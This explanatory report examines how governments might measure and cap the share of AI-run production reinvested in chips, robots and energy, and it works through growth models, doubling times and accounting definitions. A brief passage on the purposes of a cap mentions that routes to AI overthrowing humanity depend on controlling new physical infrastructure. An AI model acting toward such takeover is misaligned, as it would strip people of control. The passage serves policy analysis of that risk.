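# Measuring and capping the reinvestment of AI-run production in chips, energy and robots

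## What is the reinvestment rate of automated production, and why limit it?

The owner of a factory that makes general-purpose robots can sell them to households, where they cook and clean, or use them to build another robot factory. The same kind of robot can do either job, but only the robots building the factory add to next year's output of robots. The *reinvestment rate* is the share of output used to build more productive capacity rather than going to consumers or to owners as income. If AI systems and robots come to run factories, power plants and data centres, that share will strongly affect how fast the physical economy grows. Capping it is one way governments might try to slow that growth.

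On September 12, 2026, the Chinese firm UBTECH started production at a plant in Liuzhou that can make 10,000 humanoid robots a year, one every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that UBTECH sold 8,000 of a year's robots to households and used 2,000 to build and staff new plants. Counted in robots, its gross reinvestment rate would be 20%. If 1,500 of those 2,000 replaced worn-out robots, only 500 would add capacity, and the net rate would be 5%. A robot sold to another firm's factory would count as a sale for UBTECH but as reinvestment for the economy as a whole.

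*Automated production* is production in which AI systems and robots do the work that people did, both mental and physical. Its boundary is disputed, since almost every modern factory uses both machines and staff. *Takeoff* is a period in which AI capability, or the economy it drives, grows far faster than before. Writers on the subject usually express the speed of growth as a *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double, which equals 0.69 divided by its continuous annual growth rate. At 2% a year, roughly the present pace in rich countries, an economy doubles in about 35 years. At 7% it doubles every decade (Harford 2025, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*). An economy that doubles every year grows by 100% a year.

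### Why replacing workers matters

A firm that builds a second factory today has to find people to staff it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, treats this need for staff as what has always limited physical production, because industry can make machines and tools but not workers. Factories beyond what the workforce can run would stand idle, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out capital.

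Factories can make robots and the chips that run the AI controlling them. Once robots and chips can do a worker's job, output can be reinvested in more of every input to production, including the robots and chips that replace workers. More robots raise output, some of the extra output goes into making still more robots, and growth compounds. Economists who doubt that this will happen soon still accept the logic. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) take a textbook growth model, let capital replace labour, and get a short-run growth explosion, because extra capital no longer has diminishing returns.

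Owners would have a strong motive to reinvest. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour; it would pay for itself in six weeks. That figure is for one robot at factory prices like today's. A whole industry cannot copy itself as quickly, because it must also build factories, machine tools and a power supply.

The machinery does not determine how much of its output is reinvested. Binder notes that the same robots, materials and energy could make homes as well as factories. He calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, compared with roughly every year if it reinvested everything.

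### Three stages of an industrial explosion

An *industrial explosion* is accelerating physical growth in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe it in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They call the note rough and say they have little confidence in its numbers. They divide the process into three stages.

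It begins with AI-directed human labour. People still do the manual work, but they wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems advise them in real time and reorganise the factories around them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling as people who have lost desk jobs take up manual work. The estimate is the product of three loose guesses, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. The gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

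The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories, where robots replace the manual workers too and can do every task involved in making robots. Davidson and Hadshar picture a large set of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The set could reproduce itself only as a whole, so no single robot would need to copy itself. They tentatively estimate that the first doublings would take around a year each, whereas the latest doubling of the world's robots took six years.

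The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning manufacture by very small machines. Small things are quicker to build, and small organisms multiply faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar infer from this that robot populations could, at the very fastest, double in days or weeks. The comparison with animals makes such speeds physically plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone could engineer such machines. This is by far the most speculative part of the account.

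Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later and run more slowly than the *software feedback loop*, in which AI improves AI algorithms on chips that already exist. They expect a later start because physical tasks are more varied than AI research tasks, data on how people perform them is expensive to gather, and they involve real-world frictions that purely digital tasks don't. They expect slower progress because AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while they think robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to do so. The industrial loop also has a longer lag, since a manufacturer with a perfect robot design would still need years to make millions of robots, whereas a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends.

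### What a brake would be for

The best-known reason for a limit is to allow time for safety work. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that calls the scenario Plan A, recommends an international slowdown so that research on aligning and controlling AI can catch up with what AI can do. Davidson and Hadshar add that many of the ways AI could overthrow humanity depend on its control of new physical infrastructure, so a faster build-out would make them possible sooner.

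A limit could also give workers and institutions time to adjust. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* treats softening economic shocks as one possible aim of a limit on robots. Its author's median forecast for a large labour shock without regulation is 2031.

The remaining purpose is to stop one country or firm from outgrowing everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how this might happen without war: if output can buy labour, growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, so an early lead widens until the leader produces nearly everything. According to the same piece, a single company is less likely than a country to do this, but it is still plausible.

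### Where matters stand in December 2026

Robot production is growing fast from a tiny base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that the number had been doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work. Output has jumped since then. The Chinese manufacturer PrimeBOT raised its daily assembly capacity from 10 robots to 240 in 37 days and has made its 10,000th robot (Xinhua, *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line*, 2026).

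None of this production reproduces itself. At the Liuzhou plant, UBTECH's own robots unstack goods, load pallets and move materials alongside human operators. Robots are helping to make robots there, but people designed and built the plant and still help to run it. Denain and Rivière estimate that an industry making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 staff.

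In the model presented in *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026), robot production becomes self-amplifying only when existing robots produce new ones faster than old ones retire. The paper treats robots building robots separately from its fit to forecasts of ordinary manufacturing, and calls the process hypothetical because nobody yet has production data from which to estimate it.

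Informed guesses about when such production will arrive differ by decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate an especially demanding version, in which AI systems have enough mines, chip plants and robots to keep expanding if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he sees less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20. He points to robots that break down after days of use, unwritten know-how in chip plants, and a mine in Chile where somebody has to be on hand for the 1% of the job that a robot cannot do. Cotra regards complete independence from people as a late milestone and expects weaker ones to matter more for policy. A robot industry could also expand very quickly before reaching that point, with a few people still doing what the robots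 cannot.

No known law caps the reinvestment rate of automated production. The closest detailed proposal is Plan A, under which participating countries would cap their total production of robots and compute (the processing capacity of AI chips) at fourfold growth a year and let firms trade production permits. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but does not predict it. Its members put the odds of anything like it at 5 to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with one of them.

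Such a cap limits the number of machines, not the share of output that is reinvested. A robot sold to a household would use up a permit just as a robot in a robot factory would. A country could also stay within its quota and still put most of its other output into power stations and mines.

### The view that there is nothing to brake

Many economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, but forecasts vary widely. Harford cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next few years, and the research group Epoch AI, which suggests that growth could pass 20% once certain conditions hold.

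The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is the broadest evidence of what economists expect. It reports forecasts collected from 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual official forecasts of about 2%. The economists gave a 14% chance to a world of very rapid AI progress by 2030, in which robots perform all the tasks in autonomous factories. Even in that world, their median growth forecast was 3.5%. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, and at 7% the economy would still take ten years to double.

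Respondents pointed out that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity, that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. These reasons have little to do with doubts about AI itself. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, gives the example of electricity, which began to spread through American industry in the 1890s but did not finish displacing steam until the 1940s. The survey records opinions about an unprecedented situation, so it cannot settle the matter, but the obstacles it lists are real.

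Moll and Imas wrote in September 2026, after AI had advanced much further. They think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they still call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth needs five conditions to hold together: automation spreads quickly through the whole economy, people keep spending heavily on what machines make, firms find buyers and invest to supply them, AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the value, and AI automates research as well. The investment condition bears directly on reinvestment, because owners may not want to put most of their output into new factories if they cannot see who will buy the products.

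Binder answers that human services may well grow expensive, and some jobs may stay with people, without stopping the machines from multiplying. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This holds only if people who lose other jobs can do the remaining tasks. Lee's examples of maintenance workers and chip engineers suggest that many could not, at least at first.

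The forecasts disagree partly because they measure different things. Binder forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because mass-produced goods would become so cheap that the conversion would mislead. Moll and Imas forecast GDP, which can rise slowly while robots multiply if people spend their gains on things that machines do not make. A cap on reinvestment would limit the number of robots, chips and power stations, so it could still matter even if GDP grew slowly. But long construction times, unreliable robots and reluctant investors would also hold down the number of machines. If those obstacles are as persistent as the sceptics expect, firms will never build fast enough for a cap to have any effect.

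## How much would a cap slow growth?

A cap on the reinvestment rate slows growth only if owners would otherwise reinvest more than it allows. Its effect then depends on how quickly automated factories, power plants and robots can produce more of themselves. This relation is easiest to see in an economy that makes only one good.

### The arithmetic with one good

Suppose the good is a robot that can either build more robots or do housework. Each working robot makes *a* new robots a year. A share *s* of them joins the stock that builds robots, and households take the rest. Each year a fraction *d* of the stock wears out. The stock, and output with it, then grows at the rate

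*g* = *s* × *a* − *d*

If every new robot goes into production, *s* is 1 and growth reaches its maximum, *a* − *d*. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, Binder puts that maximum at 0.59 a year for a fully automated economy, on fairly cautious assumptions. At that rate, the stock doubles in 1.2 years. If 6% of the stock wears out each year, each robot must make 0.65 robots a year to sustain that growth. A 50% cap would reduce growth to 0.5 × 0.65 − 0.06 = 0.265 a year and raise the doubling time to 2.6 years.

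The 50% cap applies to gross output, so replacing worn-out robots uses up part of the allowance. A government could instead exempt replacements and cap the reinvested share of the remaining output, or net output. The growth rate would then be that share times the maximum rate. With a 50% cap and a maximum rate of 0.59 a year, the stock would grow at 0.295 a year and double in 2.3 years.

| Cap on the reinvested share | Doubling time if the share is of gross output | Doubling time if the share is of net output |
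|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 80% | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% | 5.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 20% | about 10 years | about 6 years |
| 10% | about 140 years | about 12 years |

The choice between a gross and a net cap matters a great deal if the cap is tight, but hardly at all if it is loose. At a gross cap of about 9%, replacements use up the whole allowance and growth stops. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed wear rate of 6% a year. In the US data that Binder uses, buildings typically lose 2 to 4% of their value a year and equipment 10 to 20%. If wear were 15% a year and the maximum rate still 0.59, a 20% gross cap would be enough to stop growth.

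Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, which is shorter than either number in the table. Under the net formula, this implies a maximum rate of about 0.83 a year, nearer the top of his range than the bottom.

A cap also shifts consumption from later to sooner. In the one-good economy, households initially consume two and a half times as much under a 50% gross cap as under an 80% one. After about five years, they would consume more under the 80% cap because that economy grows faster, even though they get only a fifth of its output.

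### Where the maximum rate comes from

No real machine copies itself alone. Steel needs ore, coal and electricity, machinery needs steel and electronics, and a factory needs all of these plus concrete. Binder therefore starts from US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 398 sectors bought from every other. He adds how much equipment and building each sector needs per dollar of yearly output, and how fast these wear out. He then looks for a list of sector outputs, *x*, that satisfies

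*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

The left side is what each sector makes in a year. On the right, *Ax* is what industries use up in production, such as the electricity that goes into aluminium. *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital every sector needs to grow at rate *g*, which leaves nothing for households. A theorem about tables of this kind shows that there is one mix of sectors in which all grow at the same pace, and that no other mix can sustain a faster one. This pace is the *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its net output.

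That mix looks little like today's economy. Construction would make up 19.5% of output instead of 4.7%, and machinery 17.1% instead of 1.1%.

Binder first computes the rate as if robots and AI systems cost nothing, then adds obstacles one at a time. The rates below are per year.

| | Plants run today's hours | Plants run around the clock, with realistic stoppages | Plants run all 168 hours of the week |
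|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and chips | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The cost of replacing workers has surprisingly little effect on the growth rate. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot body and a $425,000 share of a data centre that handles the mental work of more than a hundred workers. The data-centre figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If robots cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needed ten times the computing, the around-the-clock rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46.

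Mining matters mainly because of oil and gas. Poorer metal ores would take only about 0.02 off the rate, but building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Binder allows for this by doubling the capital that mining and fuel extraction need. He also tries a complete switch to electricity at costs projected for 2030. The rate then falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, which is probably too little for a reliable grid. So a ban on fossil fuels would slow such an economy about as much as a 60% cap on net reinvestment.

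Construction delays slow growth because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. If the economy doubles every ten months, capital in a two-year building project sits idle for more than one doubling. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Because builders commit materials gradually, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of building.

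He expects an automated economy to operate between the last two columns, which gives 0.59 to 0.95 a year, or a doubling every 9 to 14 months. A coarser version of the calculation for 18 rich countries gives an average of 0.54 with free labour and today's hours, after he drops implausible results for Britain and Ireland. The US figure on the same coarse method is also 0.54, so the result does not depend on anything peculiar to American industry. The table assumes complete automation, and the maximum would be lower if people still had to do some of the work.

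### How much would owners reinvest without a cap?

The doubling times in the one-good table compare each cap with full reinvestment, which no economy would choose. To estimate what people would choose, Binder uses the Ramsey model, a standard tool in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The chosen growth rate is

(*g* − *ρ*) / *η*

where *g* is the von Neumann rate, *ρ* is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

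In his illustration, growth is 0.32 a year when the maximum is 0.59, and 0.57 when the maximum is 0.95. These figures fit a discount rate of 10% and an *η* of 1.5. The planner reinvests 54% of net output in the first case and 60% in the second.

An 80% cap would therefore change nothing. A 50% cap on net output would lower growth from 0.32 to 0.295 a year and lengthen the 2.2-year doubling time by about two months. A 20% cap would lengthen it to nearly six years.

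The answer is sensitive to *η*, for which published estimates run from about 1 to 2. With the same discount rate and a maximum of 0.59, the planner reinvests 83% of net output if *η* is 1 and 42% if it is 2. A 50% cap would therefore restrain reinvestment seriously at an *η* of 1 but have no effect at an *η* of 2.

A planner for an isolated economy is also a poor model of rival owners. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another, which is why he calls restraint unstable in Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*. Moll and Imas's point about demand suggests less reinvestment, since owners who cannot find buyers for more output would hold back even without a law.

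### The first doublings would be slower

Everything so far assumes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes plenty of restaurant meals and few machine tools, and it cannot turn one into the other. Binder has modelled the shift to the right mix with a simplified 71-sector version of the tables. In his model, a planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to build more, without letting the output of consumer goods fall below today's level. He tracks energy production because everything else needs it and because power stations take so much capital that energy is among the slowest important sectors to expand.

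The next table shows how long energy output takes to grow if all work is automated and plants run around the clock. The lag is the delay before new capital starts to produce.

| Share of GDP saved and invested | First doubling, no lag | First doubling, half-year lag | Second doubling complete, half-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 6.0 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
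| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |

At a savings rate of 20%, the first doubling still takes less than six years if there is no lag. Saving more than about 70% does not speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods start small, can only expand so fast, and must grow before the economy can use the extra savings.

A cap would therefore slow growth least at the beginning. With a half-year lag, holding savings to 30% instead of 70% delays the first doubling by 1.2 years and the second by 2.5. If consumption stayed at today's level, the invested share would not pass 60% until the second year and would approach 90% by the fourth, so a 60% cap would have no effect at first. Slowing growth in the first few years would require a much lower cap, or a limit on something other than the invested share.

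A cap on the share of output reinvested would not limit how many hours plants run, because it limits how output is divided and leaves owners free to get more output from the capital they already have. With no cap and no lag, energy output takes 4.3 years to double if plants keep today's hours and 2.4 years if they run around the clock. Running the longer hours saves more time than raising savings from 30% to 70%.

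Converting old capital is much less of a loophole. Binder lets the planner demolish houses, shops and offices and reuse the parts, but this brings the doubling forward by a few months at most. Most existing capital supplies things people need, and much of the rest is no use for making machines.

### Limiting the start or limiting what follows

A government might try to stop the automated sector from starting instead of capping its later reinvestment. The resources that the ordinary economy puts into the sector are its *seed investment*, and another of Binder's calculations shows that the eventual growth rate depends little on them.

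Imagine that investors build a separate automated sector from nothing. Each year the ordinary economy, whose output *Y* stays constant, contributes a share *f* of that output. The automated sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital *K* grows by

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *fY*

Starting from zero, the sector has after *t* years

*K* = (*fY*/*g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the ordinary economy. If each dollar of yearly output takes *v* dollars of capital, that happens when *K* reaches *vY*. Solving for the time gives

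*T* = ln(1 + *gv*/*f*) / *g*

The share *f* appears only inside the logarithm, so large changes in it have small effects. About 13% of US GDP goes into buildings, equipment and housing, which is a rough ceiling for *f*. Binder finds that the economy doubles in about five years at that level. If investors put in only 0.1% of GDP, it doubles in about twelve years.

Cutting seed investment 130-fold therefore delays the sector's growth by about seven years. Each halving of *f* adds roughly one doubling time to the delay, which is a little over a year if *g* is 0.6. After the delay, the sector grows as fast as it would have without the cut, because *f* does not affect the long-run growth rate.

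A cap on continuing reinvestment lowers *g* itself. The following figures assume a maximum rate of 0.6 and a capital stock worth three years of output, which give results close to Binder's. With generous seeding of 13%, the first doubling takes 4.5 years if the automated sector reinvests everything and 6.9 years if it reinvests half. With seeding of 0.1% and full reinvestment, it takes 12.5 years. A very strict limit on seeding therefore delays the first doubling more than halving reinvestment does.

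The capped sector goes on to double about every 2.3 years and the sector that starts smaller about every 1.2, so the smaller one catches up after about 18 years, when each produces 37 times as much as the original economy, and then overtakes it. Growth on that scale would run into resource limits that the formula leaves out. If the aim is to gain a decade for safety research, limiting the sector's starting size might work better than the cap. However, that limit would quickly fail if it were poorly enforced, because raising *f* from 0.1% to just 1% of GDP would bring the first doubling forward by almost four years.

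### Rising costs weaken a cap

Binder's main calculation assumes that the economy can build capital at any speed for the same price per unit, apart from the lag. *GATE* (2025) presents a growth model by Epoch AI in which haste costs extra. A planner divides output between consumption, chips, research on chips and software, and other capital. If *x* is the amount of ordinary capital installed in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock, the cost as a fraction of that stock is

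*x* + *kx*²/2

where *k* is roughly the number of years over which the stock can double without serious strain. For chips the cost climbs even more steeply, because chip plants take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production and rely on specialised equipment. Chips also lose about 30% of their capacity a year to failures and obsolescence.

A cap slows growth less when the quadratic cost is added to the one-good economy. With *k* at one year, full reinvestment gives growth of 0.46 a year instead of 0.59, and half reinvestment gives 0.22 instead of 0.265. The cap therefore lowers growth by 0.23 a year instead of 0.325, because some of the investment it prevents would have been used up by expanding quickly. The example counts some delays twice, since the 0.59 already includes construction lags, but the direction of the effect is clear.

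Lags weaken a cap in the same way. In a toy model from the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, output becomes working capital only after a fixed delay. Suppose capital produces twice its own value each year, never wears out and takes a year to install. Full reinvestment then gives a growth rate of 0.85 a year, and half reinvestment gives 0.57. Halving the reinvested share cuts growth by only a third, because the delay reduces growth by a smaller proportion when growth is slower.

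Once automation is complete, GATE approaches the one-good case, with output roughly proportional to capital unless land or another fixed resource limits it. The model is more useful for seeing how obstacles interact than for predicting when growth will take off. Its default scenario shows the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. In *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*, the hosts of an economics podcast describe their astonishment at that figure, and the median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey was far lower.

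Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach the reinvested share from another direction. They ask when growth would exceed 30% a year in an economy that can buy AI workers as well as ordinary capital. Technology stays fixed, and labour has a weight of 70% in production. Ignoring depreciation, they find that growth passes 30% if the cost of an AI system that replaces one worker is no more than

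*s*^(10/7) × $150,000

where *s* is the share of output saved. At 2023 hardware prices and a middling estimate of the brain's computing power, such a system costs about $15,000, so the economy needs to save 20%. With depreciation of around 30% a year it needs about 40%. Western countries have historically saved around 20%, and some East Asian countries have reached 40%.

Inverting the condition gives the cap needed to limit growth. To keep growth below 30% a year, a government would have to hold saving under 20%, or under 40% if capital wears out quickly. In the model without depreciation, growth is proportional to *s*, as in the one-good case with a net cap.

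The agreement between the two calculations is reassuring but not independent proof, because both assume that machines can replace all labour and both use the same estimate of the brain's computing power. At the higher end of that estimate, an AI worker would cost ten times as much, and the economy would have to save everything to reach 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation also leaves out robot bodies. They do test delays, by letting investment take effect gradually over a few years, and find that growth falls only slightly.

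### What if chips run short first?

A reader of Binder's series suggested that advanced chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck, and that doubling their output every year with today's technology might be tricky, but doubted that this would prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. If chips did limit growth, a cap on total reinvestment might have no effect for years. Suppose the stock of chips could double only every two years and each chip did a fixed amount of work. The economy could then grow by at most 0.35 a year, which in the one-good case corresponds to reinvesting about 59% of net output, so a cap above that level would have no effect.

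Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips would not hold back an automated economy because they are too small a part of the capital it needs, and that a larger chip industry can compensate for long lead times. In his fastest-growing mix of industries, data centres account for 0.5% of output and all electronics for 6.4%.

Chips could limit growth even though they are a small share of output, since a production line can stop for lack of one cheap component. Binder partly accepts this objection. He acknowledges that he had not studied chips in detail and that the problem may not show in the tables, which group advanced chips with simpler products. His answer also applies to an economy already reorganized for growth, whereas the objection is strongest in the first few years, when chip plants are scarce and slow to build. His closest test is the tenfold-cost calculation, which raises the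 cost of chips but not the time needed to produce them. On present evidence, a chip shortage could well delay the first doublings, but there is less reason to expect it to last once a large automated industry is building chip plants.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

A cap fixes *s* in the growth formula, but *a*, output per unit of capital, can still rise. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how far it could rise without new inventions. Today's factories suit an economy in which labour is expensive and interest rates are low. An automated economy could do without offices and payroll departments, copy the management of the best plants, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. It could also return to older methods that used more workers and less machinery. A steel mill in 1947 employed far more people than one in 2017 but needed less capital per ton of steel, which becomes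 an advantage once robots can do the work cheaply.

Such changes raise Binder's central estimate of the maximum rate to between 1 and 2 a year. He is most confident about the savings on offices and other facilities for human staff, which bring the rate to 0.88 under his assumptions about faster building. The figures for short-lived equipment and revived methods are much rougher.

Suppose a government capped net reinvestment at 50% when the maximum growth rate was 0.59 a year, which held growth to 0.295. If the maximum rose to 1.5, the same cap would permit growth of 0.75 a year, faster than the original economy could have grown without a cap. To keep growth at 0.295, the government would have to cut the cap to about 20%, or to about 15% if the maximum reached 2.

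A gross cap would resist this better, because it penalises disposable equipment. For example, a disposable machine might make 1.3 times its own value a year but lose 30% of its value to wear, while a durable one makes 0.65 times its value and loses 6%. Without a cap, the disposable stock could grow by 100% a year and the durable stock by 59%. Under a 20% gross cap, the disposable stock would shrink by 4% a year, while the durable stock would grow by 7%. With these numbers, any gross cap below about 37% would make the durable machine the better choice for growth.

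New technology would loosen a cap further. Forethought argues that robots of constant quality would multiply at a constant rate and better robots would multiply faster. If robot technology doubled in efficiency every one to four years, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest, and all the gains went into output per robot, a net cap would have to halve just as often to keep the growth rate steady. Construction delays would reduce this effect, because at high growth rates they matter more than a machine's productivity.

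Cheaper computing has a similar effect in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, where each halving of the cost of an AI worker raises growth by about 60% at any given share. They cite a trend in which hardware prices halve every 2.5 years. If the whole cost of an AI worker followed that trend, the largest share that keeps growth below 30% would drop from 20% to 12% after one halving, and to 3% after four. Falling costs are one reason they think AI regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, where "unlikely" means a 10 to 33% chance.

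A fixed cap is even less effective in their research-driven model, where part of output pays for research and the resulting ideas make all capital more productive. Growth keeps accelerating if two numbers add up to more than one. The first is the return on research, about 0.32 on US evidence. The second measures how far output rises when the economy expands all its machines, buildings and AI workers together, and it would be about 1 if doubling them doubled output. This condition does not depend on the share of output reinvested, so a cap that held the share constant would delay the acceleration but not prevent it, unless the cap was so tight that investment no longer covered wear, or unless land, energy or some other fixed resource ran short first.

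## Could the reinvested share be measured and reported?

A government can cap the reinvestment rate only if it can calculate it, and no statistical office is known to publish such a figure. The rate is spending on new capacity divided by the output of automated production, and both can be defined in many ways. Depending on the definitions used, the same firm in the same year can show a rate of zero, 30% or 50%, and if it invests borrowed money, the rate can go far above 100%.

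### What counts as AI-controlled output?

*AI-controlled output* means the goods and services that come from automated production. Nearly every workplace still combines people and machines, so a regulator would have to decide how much of each one's output to count as AI-controlled. It could base this on who makes the decisions, who does the work, or who owns the assets.

How much production counts as AI-run depends on the test used. Suppose a car-parts plant adds $100 million of value a year. An AI system plans every shift and tells the staff what to do through headsets, as in the early stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe. Robots do 40% of the work, and a pension fund owns the plant. If the test is who makes the decisions, all $100 million counts. If it is who does the work, $40 million counts. If it is who owns the assets, nothing counts under the pension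 fund, but all $100 million would count if an AI company bought the plant, even if it ran exactly as before.

The decision test most closely addresses the worry about losing control, because an AI system that directs a thousand workers already shapes what they make. But a firm could easily evade the test by paying a manager to approve every AI plan without reading it. Inspectors could ask how often the manager changed or rejected a plan, but a low rate might only mean that the plans were good.

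Firms already keep most of the records needed for the work test, such as payrolls and machine logs. The result has to be a percentage, because counting only fully automated sites would leave out Lee's nearly automated mine in Chile. Older machinery is another problem, since an oil refinery needs few people but its pumps and valves are not AI. A regulator could compare each plant with a base year. If a product took 1,000 staff hours in 2025 and takes 400 now, 60% of its output would count as automated. But ordinary efficiency gains would count too, and new products would have no base year.

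Ownership is easy to look up but a poor guide to which production is run by AI. AI systems do not legally own factories, so a test based on ownership would have to identify AI companies, which official industry codes do not do. Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, gives its industry code as 7372 in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before selling shares to the public. That code is for packaged software, so it would also apply to a maker of accounting programs but not to a robot factory.

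The work test looks the most usable of the three. A government could also avoid much of the problem by counting all output from sites such as chip plants, data centres and robot factories, however many people work there. Some human work would then count as automated, but firms could not change the total by moving staff around.

### Which spending counts?

New chips, robots, factories, power plants and mines let an economy produce more, but most can also serve consumers. A power station may supply both homes and a robot factory, and a data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to AI research. If firms sorted these assets by intended use, the figures would soon be out of date. It seems safer to count every new asset of these types and report its current use separately. Household robots would have to be an exception, because counting them would classify consumption as reinvestment.

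Materials should not count separately as reinvestment. The price of a robot already includes its steel, so adding the steel would count it twice. A mine's ore is excluded for the same reason, although its new excavators count. Buying an existing factory does not count either, because it adds no capacity.

US companies record research as a running cost, while national statisticians treat it as investment. A reinvestment rate that left out research would omit the main source of growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's research-driven model. But much of AI companies' research spending pays for the use of chips that have already been counted as investment. Reporting research on a separate line would avoid counting those chips twice.

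Neither kind of account treats ordinary repairs as investment. A firm under a cap could exploit this by replacing a robot's arms one year and its motors the next, and calling it all maintenance. A rule might treat repairs as a purchase once they add up to half the price of a new machine.

### How the accounting changes one firm's rate

Suppose a firm called Halden, with hardly any staff, makes 50,000 robots a year. It sells 40,000 of them for $20,000 each and installs the other 10,000 in its own new factory. It buys $400 million of parts, materials and electricity, and spends another $100 million on a building and power supply for the new factory. Its existing robots and plants lose $150 million in value through wear.

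Halden's gross output is $1,000 million, made up of $800 million in sales and $200 million in robots it kept. Subtracting the purchased inputs leaves *value added* of $600 million, which is what the firm itself contributes. Subtracting wear as well leaves $450 million. Its new capital is worth $300 million, half of which makes up for wear.

| How Halden reports | Investment ($m) | Output ($m) | Reinvestment rate |
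|---|---|---|---|
| Gross investment, gross output | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Gross investment, value added | 300 | 600 | 50% |
| Both after subtracting wear | 150 | 450 | 33% |
| Value added, with its own robots valued at cost | 220 | 520 | 42% |
| Value added, with the building and power supply leased | 200 | 600 | 33% |
| Value added, with all new capital leased | 0 | 600 | 0% |

In the growth arithmetic above, a cap that ignores wear can have very different effects from one that allows for it. Another flaw of gross output is that it counts purchased inputs twice. Suppose a single automated supplier provides all of Halden's inputs, buys nothing itself and invests nothing. The two firms' gross outputs add up to $1,400 million, which gives a joint rate of 21%. If Halden bought the supplier, the inputs would no longer count as sales, so joint output would fall to $1,000 million and the rate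 would rise to 30%, although both plants ran as before. A firm could lower its rate by splitting itself into a chain of subsidiaries. Joint value added is $1,000 million with or without the merger, so a rate based on it would not change.

Using value added would also avoid a problem with revenue, which Anthropic and OpenAI count differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as a cost, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. An investment of $35 billion would be 70% of the smaller figure and 50% of the larger. Value added is the same under both methods because it excludes purchased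 inputs such as the provider's cut.

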